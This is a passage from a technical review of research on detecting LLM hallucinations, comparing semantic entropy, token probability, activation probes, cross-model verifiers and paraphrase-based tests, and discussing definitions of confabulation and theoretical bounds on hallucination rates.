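The number of consistent errors can stay steady while the errors themselves change. A larger model may correct some repeated errors but give other wrong answers more often. If the probability of a wrong answer rises from 0.85 to 0.98, the chance that it appears in all 15 samples rises from 9% to 74%. An error that used to vary can then count as consistent, even though the model has learned no new falsehood. Tan and colleagues' totals don't show how many errors became consistent and how many stopped being so.

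Faulty reference answers could also keep the count from falling. If the reference is wrong and a model always gives the right answer, the test records a consistent error that no improvement in the model will remove. Wei and colleagues estimate that even in SimpleQA, a careful dataset, about 3% of questions have problems of this sort, including ambiguous wording and contradictory sources. Tan and colleagues reviewed 300 of their labels by hand and disagreed with one, but if the reviewers relied on the same reference answers, they would not have caught this problem.

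The choice of questions affects the mix of errors at least as much. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) uses a related test, sorting errors by whether they persist when the prompt changes. Most errors on TruthfulQA persisted. On Med-HALT, a medical test, a much higher share looked like random guessing, even where overall accuracy was comparable. Tan and colleagues found their trend in two model families on short trivia and science questions, so it may not hold for every subject.

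### How detectors perform on each kind of error

To compare detectors fairly, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and dataset, with equal numbers of errors and of right answers in both. The errors in one set were all consistent, and those in the other were all inconsistent. The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model.

The researchers tested four kinds of detector. Token probability is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. Self-judged truth is the probability the model assigns to "true" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true or false. The third detector is semantic entropy, computed from ten samples, and the fourth is a probe on the model's activations. The table gives each detector's range of AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and dataset, and the average fall in AUROC from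 inconsistent to consistent errors.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.19 |
| Self-judged truth | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.12 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.42 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.14 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.10 |

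Semantic entropy drops from the best training-free detector to no better than chance on consistent errors. Much of that drop is built into the test, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors by requiring all samples to agree, which makes semantic entropy zero or close to it.

In fact, the selection almost guarantees a score below 0.5. An AUROC counts a tie between a wrong and a right answer as half a win. If every wrong answer scores zero and a share $f$ of the right answers also scores zero, then

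$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{f}{2}.$$

With 90% of right answers unanimous, that gives 0.45, because the other 10% look more suspect than any of the errors. Two of the eight scores for semantic entropy are slightly above 0.5, so a few errors must have scored above zero, perhaps because a new batch of samples contained a stray answer.

The selection also makes semantic entropy look better than it is on inconsistent errors, since each of these errors was included because at least one sample disagreed. Neither figure is a good guide to how well the method would work on ordinary questions, where both kinds of error occur together.

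The selection also puts token probability at a disadvantage, though less directly. When one short answer has nearly all the probability, its tokens can't be very improbable.

The drops for self-judged truth and the probes are smaller but more informative, because neither method measures agreement among samples. If a probe detected only falsehood, it should do equally well on both kinds of error. The drop of 0.10 to 0.14 suggests that it partly detects uncertainty, which consistent errors lack. Still, probes trained on the same dataset score 0.75 to 0.86 on consistent errors, so a model's activations contain some information about these errors that its samples do not.

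These results imply that resampling will work less well on a model whose remaining errors are mostly repeated. In the example of the small and the large model, an average AUROC of 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on repeated ones would give a combined score of 0.82 for the small model and 0.74 for the large one, which makes fewer errors but repeats a larger share of them.

Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, reports a fall of this kind on TriviaQA. The best of six resampling methods scored 0.81 on Llama 3 8B but only about 0.65 on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The order reversed on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. There the best method scored 0.67 on Llama 3 8B and 0.77 to 0.79 on the two larger models. So resampling seems to keep working on obscure subjects, where even a strong model's answers vary.

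Chauhan also shows why token probability and resampling don't always miss the same errors. *DECK* sorts errors by agreement between samples and by token probability. If an answer varies between samples but its tokens have high probability each time, only resampling might detect the error. Token probability may detect an error that repeats in every sample, provided the tokens have low probability. Both methods fail when agreement and token probability are high. The remaining options are to have a different model judge the answer or to examine the first model's internals.

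### Telling unanimous right answers from unanimous wrong ones

A user who gets ten identical answers to a question needs something besides their agreement to tell whether they are right. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether another signal could separate right answers from wrong ones, using only questions on which all samples shared one meaning.

The experiments tested Qwen3 8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA and a Chinese version of SimpleQA. Qwen3's unanimous answers were wrong 44% of the time on the Chinese questions and 25% of the time on TriviaQA. For ERNIE, the figures were 23% and 14%. Semantic entropy is zero whenever the answers are unanimous, so its AUROC on those questions is exactly 0.5.

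Ma and colleagues' alternative, semantic energy, uses logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each possible next token. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, but this discards their overall level. Logits of 10 and 8 for two tokens give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 2 and 0. Ma and colleagues propose that high logits indicate a subject that appeared often in the training data.

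Their score groups the answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, but then averages the negative logits in a group instead of comparing the groups' probabilities. If $n$ answers all fall into one group, answer $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of its token $t$, the score is

$$U = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_{i,t}.$$

A higher semantic energy score marks an answer as more suspect. On unanimous answers, the score had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67, which is better than chance but means it would rate a wrong answer as less suspect than a right one in about 33% to 41% of comparisons. Across all questions, its AUROCs were 0.03 to 0.06 higher than those of semantic entropy.

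The theory behind the score is weak. Adding 100 to every logit changes no probability, so training does not directly make the overall level of the logits meaningful. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits are not strictly an energy and behave like one only as a side effect of how developers initialise and regularise a network. The score also requires access to the logits, so it is mostly useful to people who run the model themselves.

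### Probes on popular misconceptions

TruthfulQA contains myths and misconceptions, so resampling should do badly on it, and it does. *The Confidence Manifold* reports a wide gap between probes and semantic entropy on this dataset, though the size of the gap differs slightly between versions. In one version, semantic entropy scores 0.55 to 0.60 on four models, while probes score 0.80 to 0.94 on the same four.

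A researcher can build a simple probe by averaging the last-token activations for right answers and, separately, for wrong ones. The probe counts a new answer as right if its activations lie closer to the "right" average. This probe scored within 0.02 of a trained classifier. It also needs few labels. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 25 labelled examples gave 90% of the performance of the full dataset. The information that separates right answers from wrong ones occupies between two and eight dimensions, although the activations have at least 768.

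Differences in length between right and wrong answers explain little of the probes' performance, since a probe that used only length scored 0.54. The probes also kept their accuracy on paraphrases of answers that were not in their training data.

This experiment doesn't show that probes solve the problem of repeated errors, because its probes never judged an answer that the model had produced. They judged the right and wrong answers that come with TruthfulQA, which the researchers fed to the model. A model may process a false sentence it is given differently from one it has just generated. Tan and colleagues' scores are lower but closer to real use, because they concern models' own greedy answers.

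The other reason is that the probes transfer badly. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average scores of 0.39 to 0.66 across three other datasets: SciQ, a set of common-sense questions and a set of claims to verify. On HaluEval, a collection of answers with deliberate hallucinations, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, so they tended to rate the wrong answers as better. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. Both datasets contain a usable signal, but the direction that separates correct from incorrect answers in one is almost perpendicular to the direction that does so in the other.

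Training a probe on several datasets at once raised its average score on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral 7B and from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2 7B, but barely helped for the smallest GPT-2. A probe meant for a new subject therefore needs labelled examples from a range of other subjects, and ideally from the new subject itself.

The activations' advantage over simpler methods was also specific to misconceptions. On the three other datasets, asking Qwen2 7B whether an answer was true scored 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as using the activations. On TruthfulQA, asking the model scored only 0.48, compared with 0.93 for the activations. A model that favours a myth tends to endorse it when asked, so asking the model is not a useful check for this kind of error.

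*The Confidence Manifold* tests whether the direction found by the probe affects what the model writes, by adding it to the activations of Qwen2 7B while the model answers TruthfulQA questions. Pushing towards "wrong" raised the error rate from 56% to 61%, and pushing towards "right" lowered it to 52%. A random direction changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. The probe's direction therefore has some influence on the answers, but most of the errors remained even with the strongest push.

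### Bringing in a second model

If a model's own activations are only a partial guide, another model's may help. Tan and colleagues chose this approach because different models seldom repeated the same wrong answer in their data. Their cross-model probe works as follows:

- Run the original model on its question and answer, and use a probe on its activations to compute an error score $s_M$.
- Give the same question and answer to a second model, the verifier, and use a separate probe on the verifier's activations to compute another score $s_V$.
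- Mix the two scores with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, chosen for the best results on held-out questions.

The final score is

$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V.$$

The verifier processes the text once without writing an answer of its own, so the method takes much less compute than drawing ten more samples.

Adding the verifier raised the average AUROC on consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when training and test questions came from the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different ones. The scores improved in all 16 comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.10.

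Tan and colleagues also varied the verifier while keeping Qwen2.5 7B as the original model. Its own probe scored 0.825 on SciQ's consistent errors.

| Verifier | Weight on the verifier ($\lambda$) | Verifier's probe alone | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

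The small verifiers are no better than the original model at spotting its errors, but mixing in their scores still helps a little, so they must catch some errors that the original model's probe misses. With the large verifiers, most of the gain comes from the verifier alone. The best weighting for Qwen2.5 72B leaves out the original model's activations completely. The method then amounts to a larger model checking a smaller one's work, which is less useful to someone who already uses the strongest model available.

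The cross-model probe has other limits. It needs labelled training questions, access to the verifier's activations, and a verifier that doesn't share the error. Tan and colleagues tested it only on short answers to trivia and science questions.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, propose a method that needs only the text of answers. They sample answers from several models of about the same size and measure how similar the answers are in meaning. If $S_{\text{self}}$ is the average similarity among one model's own answers, and $S_{\text{cross}}$ is their average similarity to the answers from the whole group of models, the method uses

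$$U_{\text{self}} = 1 - S_{\text{self}}, \qquad U_{\text{between}} = S_{\text{self}} - S_{\text{cross}}.$$

A model that always repeats one answer has a $U_{\text{self}}$ of zero, whether it is right or wrong. If the group's answers match that answer only a quarter of the time, $U_{\text{between}}$ is 0.75, which flags it as suspect. Hamidieh and colleagues add the two terms to get a total score. The self-similarity then cancels, leaving

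$$U_{\text{total}} = 1 - S_{\text{cross}}.$$

In other words, the total is just a measure of how far a model's answers are from those of the group.

Disagreement between models separated wrong answers from right ones best where a model's own samples varied least, which is where resampling fails. With the same number of samples overall, the total score improved the average AUROC on all ten main tasks, by as much as 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. On SimpleQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gain on TruthfulQA was small.

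Hamidieh and colleagues found that the method works best when models converge on the same right answer and scatter when they are wrong. It works badly for summaries, where good answers can differ, and underestimates the risk when all the models learned from similar data and make the same mistake. Resampling a single model has the same two weaknesses, and comparing several models doesn't remove them.

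Another option is to ask a second model whether an answer is correct. In Chauhan's tests on TriviaQA, GPT-4o judged Llama 3 8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.84, slightly better than the best resampling method. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged GPT-4o's answers, it scored 0.65, the same as resampling. TriviaQA is easy for GPT-4o, so its remaining errors may be unusually hard to detect, or may be faults in the dataset that no judge could detect.

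All these methods did badly on questions that have no answer. Chauhan gave three models 500 such questions from the SelfAware dataset, which they should have declined to answer. The models made up a confident answer 88% to 93% of the time. The best of the 15 scores Chauhan tried, which included scores from other models acting as judges, reached 0.59 for Llama 3 8B and 0.53 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe on one of Llama's middle layers did slightly better, at 0.63, while a probe on its last layer scored below 0.5. Llama gave only 36 acceptable responses, so the exact figures are uncertain.

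## Testing an error by rephrasing the question

Resampling repeats a question word for word, so it can't reveal a right answer that the model gives only to a different wording. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, give the example of "Is 3691 a prime number?" Three samples from their model all answered no, but for different reasons. Two gave 7 and 13 as divisors and one gave 7 and 19, though none of these numbers divides 3691. The model correctly answered yes to "Is the number 3691 prime?" and also got two other rewordings right.

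### Earlier checks that vary the prompt

SAC3 turns this observation into a detector. A language model writes ten questions that mean the same as the original, and a further prompt filters out any that don't. The model under test answers each one, and the score is the share of answers that disagree with the original answer. SAC3 compares question-answer pairs, because a yes to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with a no to "Does 3691 have any factors besides 1 and itself?"

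For open questions answered by GPT-3.5, rewording the question worked better than sampling the original ten times. The AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.81 on HotpotQA and from 0.71 to 0.77 on a set of real Google searches. The gain on prime numbers was far larger, from 0.66 to 0.99, but it is hard to interpret because every number in that test was prime and Zhang and colleagues wrote the false answers themselves. A model that answered yes to every reworded question would get a perfect score even if it could not recognise a prime. SAC3 is still a standard baseline, and *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) uses it as one of four.

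*Rethinking Hallucinations* tested 16 models, mostly by shuffling the answer options or the worked examples in the prompt instead of rewording the question. On the medical test Med-HALT, the overall accuracy of Llama 2 13B Chat stayed near 35% despite shuffling, but on about 60% of the questions, its answer depended on the order of the options. Accuracy can stay stable despite this because some answers become right while others become wrong.

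One Med-HALT question concerned a pregnant patient with suspected Lyme disease. Two versions of Llama 3 8B each chose a wrong drug. When the order of the options changed, the version without post-training changed its choice, while the post-trained version kept choosing tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy.

### One right answer is enough

SAC3 and *Rethinking Hallucinations* measure whether a model's answers agree. The test that Kim and colleagues published in October 2026 instead checks whether any of the answers is right. They are concerned partly about wasted effort, since in their review most papers that concluded a model needed outside knowledge had not first checked whether a different prompt would correct the error.

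The test starts from a question that a model failed to answer correctly. Researchers ask it again under many conditions, each of which combines a paraphrase, an instruction and a decoding setting. The question then gets one of three labels:

- semantic illusion, if at least one condition brings out the right answer;
- expressed uncertainty, if no condition brings out the right answer but the model admits doubt in at least one;
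- confabulation, if the model is wrong and shows no doubt under every condition, including the original one.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. A single right answer outweighs everything else, and a single "I don't know" outweighs any number of confident errors. Suppose 149 of 150 conditions produce confident wrong answers. The question is a semantic illusion if the last answer is right, and it counts as expressed uncertainty if the last answer is "I don't know". (The formal definition has an odd consequence. If the model first answered "I don't know" and later gave the right answer, the question is also a semantic illusion, although the original response contained no falsehood.)

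The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two" without applying their knowledge that the ark was Noah's.

The full test uses 30 paraphrases, three instructions such as "Return a concise answer only. No explanation.", and five decoding settings. One setting is greedy and the other four sample, so the test includes resampling as well as rephrasing. The sampling settings use a temperature of 0.2 or 0.7 and draw only from the most probable tokens that together cover 80% or 95% of the probability. Running every combination produces 450 answers per question, or 600 with a fourth instruction that allows "I don't know".

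An AI system wrote the paraphrases, and Kim and colleagues checked that they kept the question's meaning and contained no hints, since a prompt's framing can cause or correct an error. They also measured how much each paraphrase changed the log-probability of the right answer. The changes were centred on zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so the right answers did not come from paraphrases that gave them away.

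### The clash over "confabulation"

In OATML's 2024 paper, a confabulation is a wrong answer that varies. In the 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues, the wrong answer may vary or stay the same, as long as no rewording of the question corrects it. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. The table gives an example of each combination of results on these two tests.

| | Some condition brings out the right answer | No condition brings out the right answer |
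|---|---|---|
| Samples repeat the same wrong answer | "Is 3691 a prime number?" always gets a no, but a rewording gets a yes | The post-trained Llama 3 8B chooses tetracycline whatever the order of the options |
| Answers vary between samples | The target of sotorasib is sometimes KRAS G12C (right) and sometimes KRAS G12D (wrong) | DeepSeek-V3 gives three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday |

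The two examples on the right are provisional because nobody put them through the full test, and some untried wording might lead to the right answer.

OATML's term covers the bottom row and Kim and colleagues' term covers the right-hand column, so they overlap only on the birthday example. OATML used sotorasib to illustrate a confabulation. The 2026 test classifies it as a semantic illusion whenever the original answer is wrong, because simply sampling again can produce the right one.

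The right-hand column also combines errors that have little else in common. It includes both a model that invents a new birthday each time and one that claims under every wording that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Semantic entropy would flag the invented birthdays but not the Great Wall claim. The 2026 label therefore indicates that rewording won't fix an error, but not whether resampling would detect it.

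Kim and colleagues take the word "confabulation" from medicine, where it describes false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive. They hypothesise that errors which persist however the question is reworded come from absent or inaccessible memory. This explanation fits the birthday example better than the myth, because a model that always repeats a popular misconception may have learned the wrong answer in training and so have no gap to fill.

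*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) uses "confabulation" in a third sense, for an answer that falls outside the range of plausible responses to the question, such as one that refers to an invented institution. It puts wrong answers that closely resemble right ones, like "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, in a separate category. An invented birthday would presumably belong in that category, since a wrong date looks just like a right one. It would then be a confabulation in the 2024 and 2026 senses but not in Marín's.

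Some researchers avoid the word "confabulation". *Rethinking Hallucinations* uses "randomness" and "prompt-agnostic errors", partly so as not to make claims about what a model knows. Its "randomness" also includes right answers that change with the prompt, because a user can't rely on those either. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) calls repeated errors "Ghost" hallucinations and varying ones "Flickering". Anyone comparing confabulation rates from two papers needs to check which definition each uses.

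### What the test found

Kim and colleagues applied the test to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models had no source text to consult, so they could answer correctly only from what they had learned in training or by guessing.

About ten paraphrases were enough to give stable labels, which agreed with the labels from all 30 paraphrases at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The same pattern appeared in Phi-3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B. Decoding settings affected the wording of answers more than their labels. Llama's answers had identical wording across conditions only 34% of the time, but their labels agreed 85% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend about ten paraphrases with greedy or low-temperature decoding, which takes much less computation than the full test.

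An answer that is stable across paraphrases of the same kind may not be stable under other changes. Changing the instructions affected the share of each label much more than changing the number of paraphrases did.

| Instructions in the test | Confabulation (2026 sense) | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask only for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| The same three, plus one that allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

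Allowing the models to answer "I don't know" changed the label of nearly nine in ten confabulations, almost always to expressed uncertainty. The models may have seemed sure of these answers partly because the other instructions didn't offer that option. But one admission of doubt anywhere in the test is enough to change the label, so the drop in confabulations from 36% to 4% doesn't mean the models would usually abstain on these questions.

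The percentages are also a poor guide to ordinary use. Kim and colleagues built a controlled set of questions to study all their categories, and a different set would give different percentages. Both models are small by late-2026 standards.

Kim and colleagues then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original questions, without the paraphrases or the labels. The next table shows averages for the methods that rely on uncertainty, including SelfCheckGPT. The column headings use the 2026 labels.

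| Result | Instructions used for labelling | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that detectors missed | Answer only | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Errors that detectors missed | "I don't know" allowed | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Detected errors that methods corrected | Answer only | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Detected errors that methods corrected | "I don't know" allowed | 2% | 30% | 0.4% |

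The clearest difference is that methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations.

Some of this gap follows from how the labels work. A question is labelled a semantic illusion because the model has already answered it correctly at least once, so any method that makes the model answer again has a fair chance of getting it right. With a confabulation, all the earlier attempts failed, so another will probably fail too. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were never given the paraphrases, and that the gap also appears among methods that don't use paraphrasing. This shows that the methods and the labels didn't rely on the same prompts, but semantic illusions still have the advantage of being questions that the model can sometimes answer.

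The results for methods that add outside knowledge are more informative, because these methods don't depend on what the model can already produce. They corrected about 20% of confabulations, far more than the other methods did, but a smaller share than they corrected among semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often lacks the particular fact the model needs.

Detection shows a weaker pattern. With answer-only labels, the detectors missed 34% of confabulations and about the same share of semantic illusions. With "I don't know" allowed, they missed 50% of confabulations. I wouldn't put much weight on this rise, because the 50% figure covers only the 4% of errors on which the model never admitted doubt, and the detectors varied widely (the standard deviation was 34 percentage points).

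The detectors also gave their highest hallucination scores to expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues don't define as hallucination. With answer-only labels, the average score was 0.61 for expressed uncertainty, 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. A benchmark that counts "I don't know" as a hallucination would therefore make these detectors look better than they are at finding confident falsehoods.

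The most useful signal depended on the type of error. Methods that look for words of doubt in the model's answer were the worst at detecting confabulations, which contain no such words. Methods that use internal activations did best among the uncertainty-based approaches, and they detected confabulations better than semantic illusions.

### Lucky guesses

A right answer somewhere in the test doesn't prove that the model knew it. Suppose a model guesses a birthday evenly from 365 dates. In $n$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one hit is

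$$1 - \left(\frac{364}{365}\right)^n.$$

Ten paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings make 150 attempts. If a model guesses dates independently and at random, there is a 34% chance that at least one guess is right and the question counts as a semantic illusion. With all 30 paraphrases, the chance is 71%. These figures probably overstate the problem because real attempts aren't independent. A model at a low temperature keeps giving the same few dates. Ten paraphrases with one instruction and greedy decoding would reduce the chance to about 3%. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether 3691 is prime, even a few rewordings will usually produce a right answer by luck.

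The models answered most rewordings of a typical semantic illusion incorrectly, but they were right too often for their success to be a single lucky guess. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma gave the right answer on 17% of the rewordings and Llama on 13%. These rates are much better than random guessing among birthdays, and about what one would expect from a model choosing blindly among six to eight plausible answers.

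In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use a much stricter test. They ask four questions about each fact. Two ask for one half of the fact in different wordings, and two give that half and ask for the other. If the fact is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, one pair asks for the club and the other for the band. They sample eight answers to each question, and count a fact as known only if more than half of the model's gradable answers to each of the four questions are right. The median semantic illusion would almost certainly fail this test.

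Kim and colleagues' rule requires a single success in any one condition, while Calderon and colleagues' rule requires a majority of successes in every condition. The first rule suits someone who wants to know whether the model can reach the right answer at all, and the second is better for someone deciding whether to rely on it.

Calderon and colleagues also compared questions that closely followed the text of Wikipedia with more natural rewordings, across 13 models, and found no significant difference in performance in any of 104 tests. Wording may still matter for some questions, since gains on some can cancel losses on others, as they did on Med-HALT. But the result raises the possibility that many semantic illusions were answered correctly because of another random draw rather than a better wording. The paraphrases' near-zero average effect on the probability of the right answer also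 supports this possibility. A test that changes the wording and the random draw together can't separate the two explanations. Comparing greedy answers across paraphrases would come closer to separating them.

### Errors that survive every rewording

A model may still have the right answer even if no rewording has brought it out. Testing more conditions can reclassify an error from a confabulation to a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because a right answer already observed still counts. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their confabulation rate as an upper bound on the share of errors for which the model can't produce the right answer.

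Kim and colleagues' three main instructions also leave out a major source of right answers, because they all ask for a bare answer and give the model no room to reason. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested 16 models, including the same versions of Llama and Gemma, on TriviaQA and two similar sets of English questions. For questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered wrongly without reasoning, they sampled 16 answers with step-by-step reasoning, and at least one was right on 59% of the questions. Some of these right answers may be lucky, but some of Kim and colleagues' confabulations would probably count as semantic illusions if the test allowed reasoning.

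Sok and colleagues also supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model continue, leaving out questions where that token was the whole answer. In 13 of the 16 models, this corrected 40% to 50% of the errors.

This isn't a fair rewording, because the token gives away part of the answer. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without remembering anything about the Games. To control for this, Sok and colleagues compared the right first token with a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and that the model had rated about equally probable. They used only questions for which the right first token was not among the model's leading candidates. If the right token helped only by narrowing the options, the model should have continued from both tokens with similar confidence.

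The four models in this comparison continued the right start more confidently on 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with 50% by chance. This modest effect suggests that they had learned something about answers they did not produce, but it was of little use in finding those answers. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B search possible first characters without a hint, the model usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the right one.

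## Whether varying answers show that knowledge is missing

OATML attributes arbitrary confabulations to a lack of knowledge. Written out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. A model that lacks a fact spreads its probability over many plausible answers.
2. Sampling the model several times exposes this spread.
3. So if a model's answers vary, it lacks the fact.

The second step is sound if there are enough samples, but the conclusion still doesn't follow, because ignorance may not be the only cause of varying answers. Similarly, a doctor can't diagnose flu from a fever alone, even though flu usually causes one, because many people with a fever have some other illness.

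How reliably varying answers indicate missing knowledge depends on how often answers vary for other reasons. Suppose a model lacks 100 of 1,000 facts, and its answers vary on 90 of those 100. If its answers also vary on a tenth of the 900 facts it has, or another 90, then only half of the questions with varying answers involve a missing fact.

"Lacking a fact" can also mean different things. The training data may never have contained the fact, or the model may not have stored it. A model may also have stored a fact but fail to produce it when asked.

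### Why a model guesses at facts it has never seen

The best support for the first step is a theorem about arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model that hasn't seen the post can't tell its claim from thousands of similar false ones. By contrast, a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and use it to work out that 572 is smaller than 120,523.

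Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many arbitrary facts a model has missed. If we remove one example at random from the training data, the remaining data lacks its fact only if that fact appeared exactly once. A new example from the same source is about as likely as the removed one to contain a fact that the remaining data lacks, so the share of examples whose fact appears once is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new.

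Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model produces false statements of this kind at a rate close to that share, even if its training text contains no errors. Their theorem covered text written without a prompt, and in 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know".

In the 2025 version, each question has one right answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. If every question has at least $m$ possible wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99% the model's error rate satisfies

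$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model gives answers to which it assigns a probability above $1/m$ with how often those answers occur in the distribution the training data came from.

Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, each person has 364 wrong dates, and there are 100 million training examples. For a calibrated model, $\delta$ is zero and the bound is

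$$0.20 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln 10^8}{10^4} \approx 0.20 - 0.005 - 0.015 = 0.18.$$

So the model must get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model would get no more than about 20.1% wrong. With only a million training examples, the lower bound would drop below 8%.

The proof treats the language model as a classifier that counts an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/m$. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's when the classifier is tested on an even mix of valid answers and random wrong ones. If a question never appeared in training, the model's probabilities can't depend on the right answer, which could just as well have been picked after training. The classifier is therefore wrong half the time on such questions, and doubling that rate means the model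 is wrong on nearly all of them.

The model behind the upper bound memorises every answer in its training data, including facts that appear only once, and guesses evenly on questions it hasn't seen. So the model doesn't have to get those facts wrong, and they only help to estimate how many questions it hasn't seen.

### From frequent errors to varied ones

The theorem is about how often a model is wrong, but the argument about missing knowledge depends on its wrong answers varying. Calibration connects the two. A model that always answered "1 January" when it had no information would be wrong as often as one that guessed evenly. But it would give a probability of 1 to an answer that is right once in 365 times, so it could stay calibrated overall only by being underconfident about other facts. A calibrated model would normally spread its guesses, as the first step of the argument requires.

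This works well for birthdays because every date is about equally likely, but other facts have patterns. Suppose a model's training data doesn't include a certain Icelandic singer's birthplace. Reykjavík is a sensible guess, and a calibrated model might give it most of the probability. If the singer was born elsewhere, the model would repeat the wrong answer in most samples. So even a calibrated model's answers may hardly vary on a fact it hasn't learned.

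The lower bound applies only to calibrated models, which in practice means base models, those that have had only pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a simple program could avoid hallucination by looking answers up in a database, using a calculator for sums and otherwise saying "I don't know". Post-training can also teach a model to abstain, although tests that reward guessing discourage this. A chatbot that gives three different birthdays has therefore failed to abstain, as well as having spread its probability over several dates.

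The theorem also doesn't explain every invented fact. Kalai and Vempala note that the title of a published article usually appears in several places, such as indexes and its authors' CVs. They find no statistical reason for a model to invent such titles, yet models often do. One possible cause is limited capacity, since a model's parameters must also store many other kinds of information. A model that gives a different title each time may still have been trained on the right one many times.

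### Right answers among the varying ones

One way to test whether variation means ignorance is to look for signs of the right answer inside the model. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at a temperature of 1, using versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with and without post-training. They sorted the questions by the pattern of answers:

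- the model refuses to answer in at least half of the samples;
- the right answer appears in at least half;
- one wrong answer appears in at least half;
- a right and a wrong answer each appear at least five times, with counts no more than five apart;
- more than ten different answers appear.

Asked who wrote the novel *The Kill List*, the post-trained Mistral model gave 22 different names. Frederick Forsyth, the right answer, came up once. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, which is correct, once. (Under the strict rule that Tan and colleagues use, a single right answer is enough to make the Caerleon error inconsistent.)

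Orgad and colleagues then trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probe's input is the model's activations at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They used the probe to choose one of the 30 samples for each question. The table gives the percentage of questions the post-trained Mistral model answered correctly under four ways of choosing an answer.

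| Pattern in the 30 samples | Greedy answer | Random sample | Most common answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in at least half, with some errors | 88 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| One wrong answer in at least half, right answer at least once | 11 | 15 | 0 | 53 |
| Right and wrong answers about equally common | 32 | 45 | 50 | 78 |
| More than ten answers, right answer at least once | 23 | 19 | 38 | 56 |
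| All questions | 63 | 64 | 67 | 71 |

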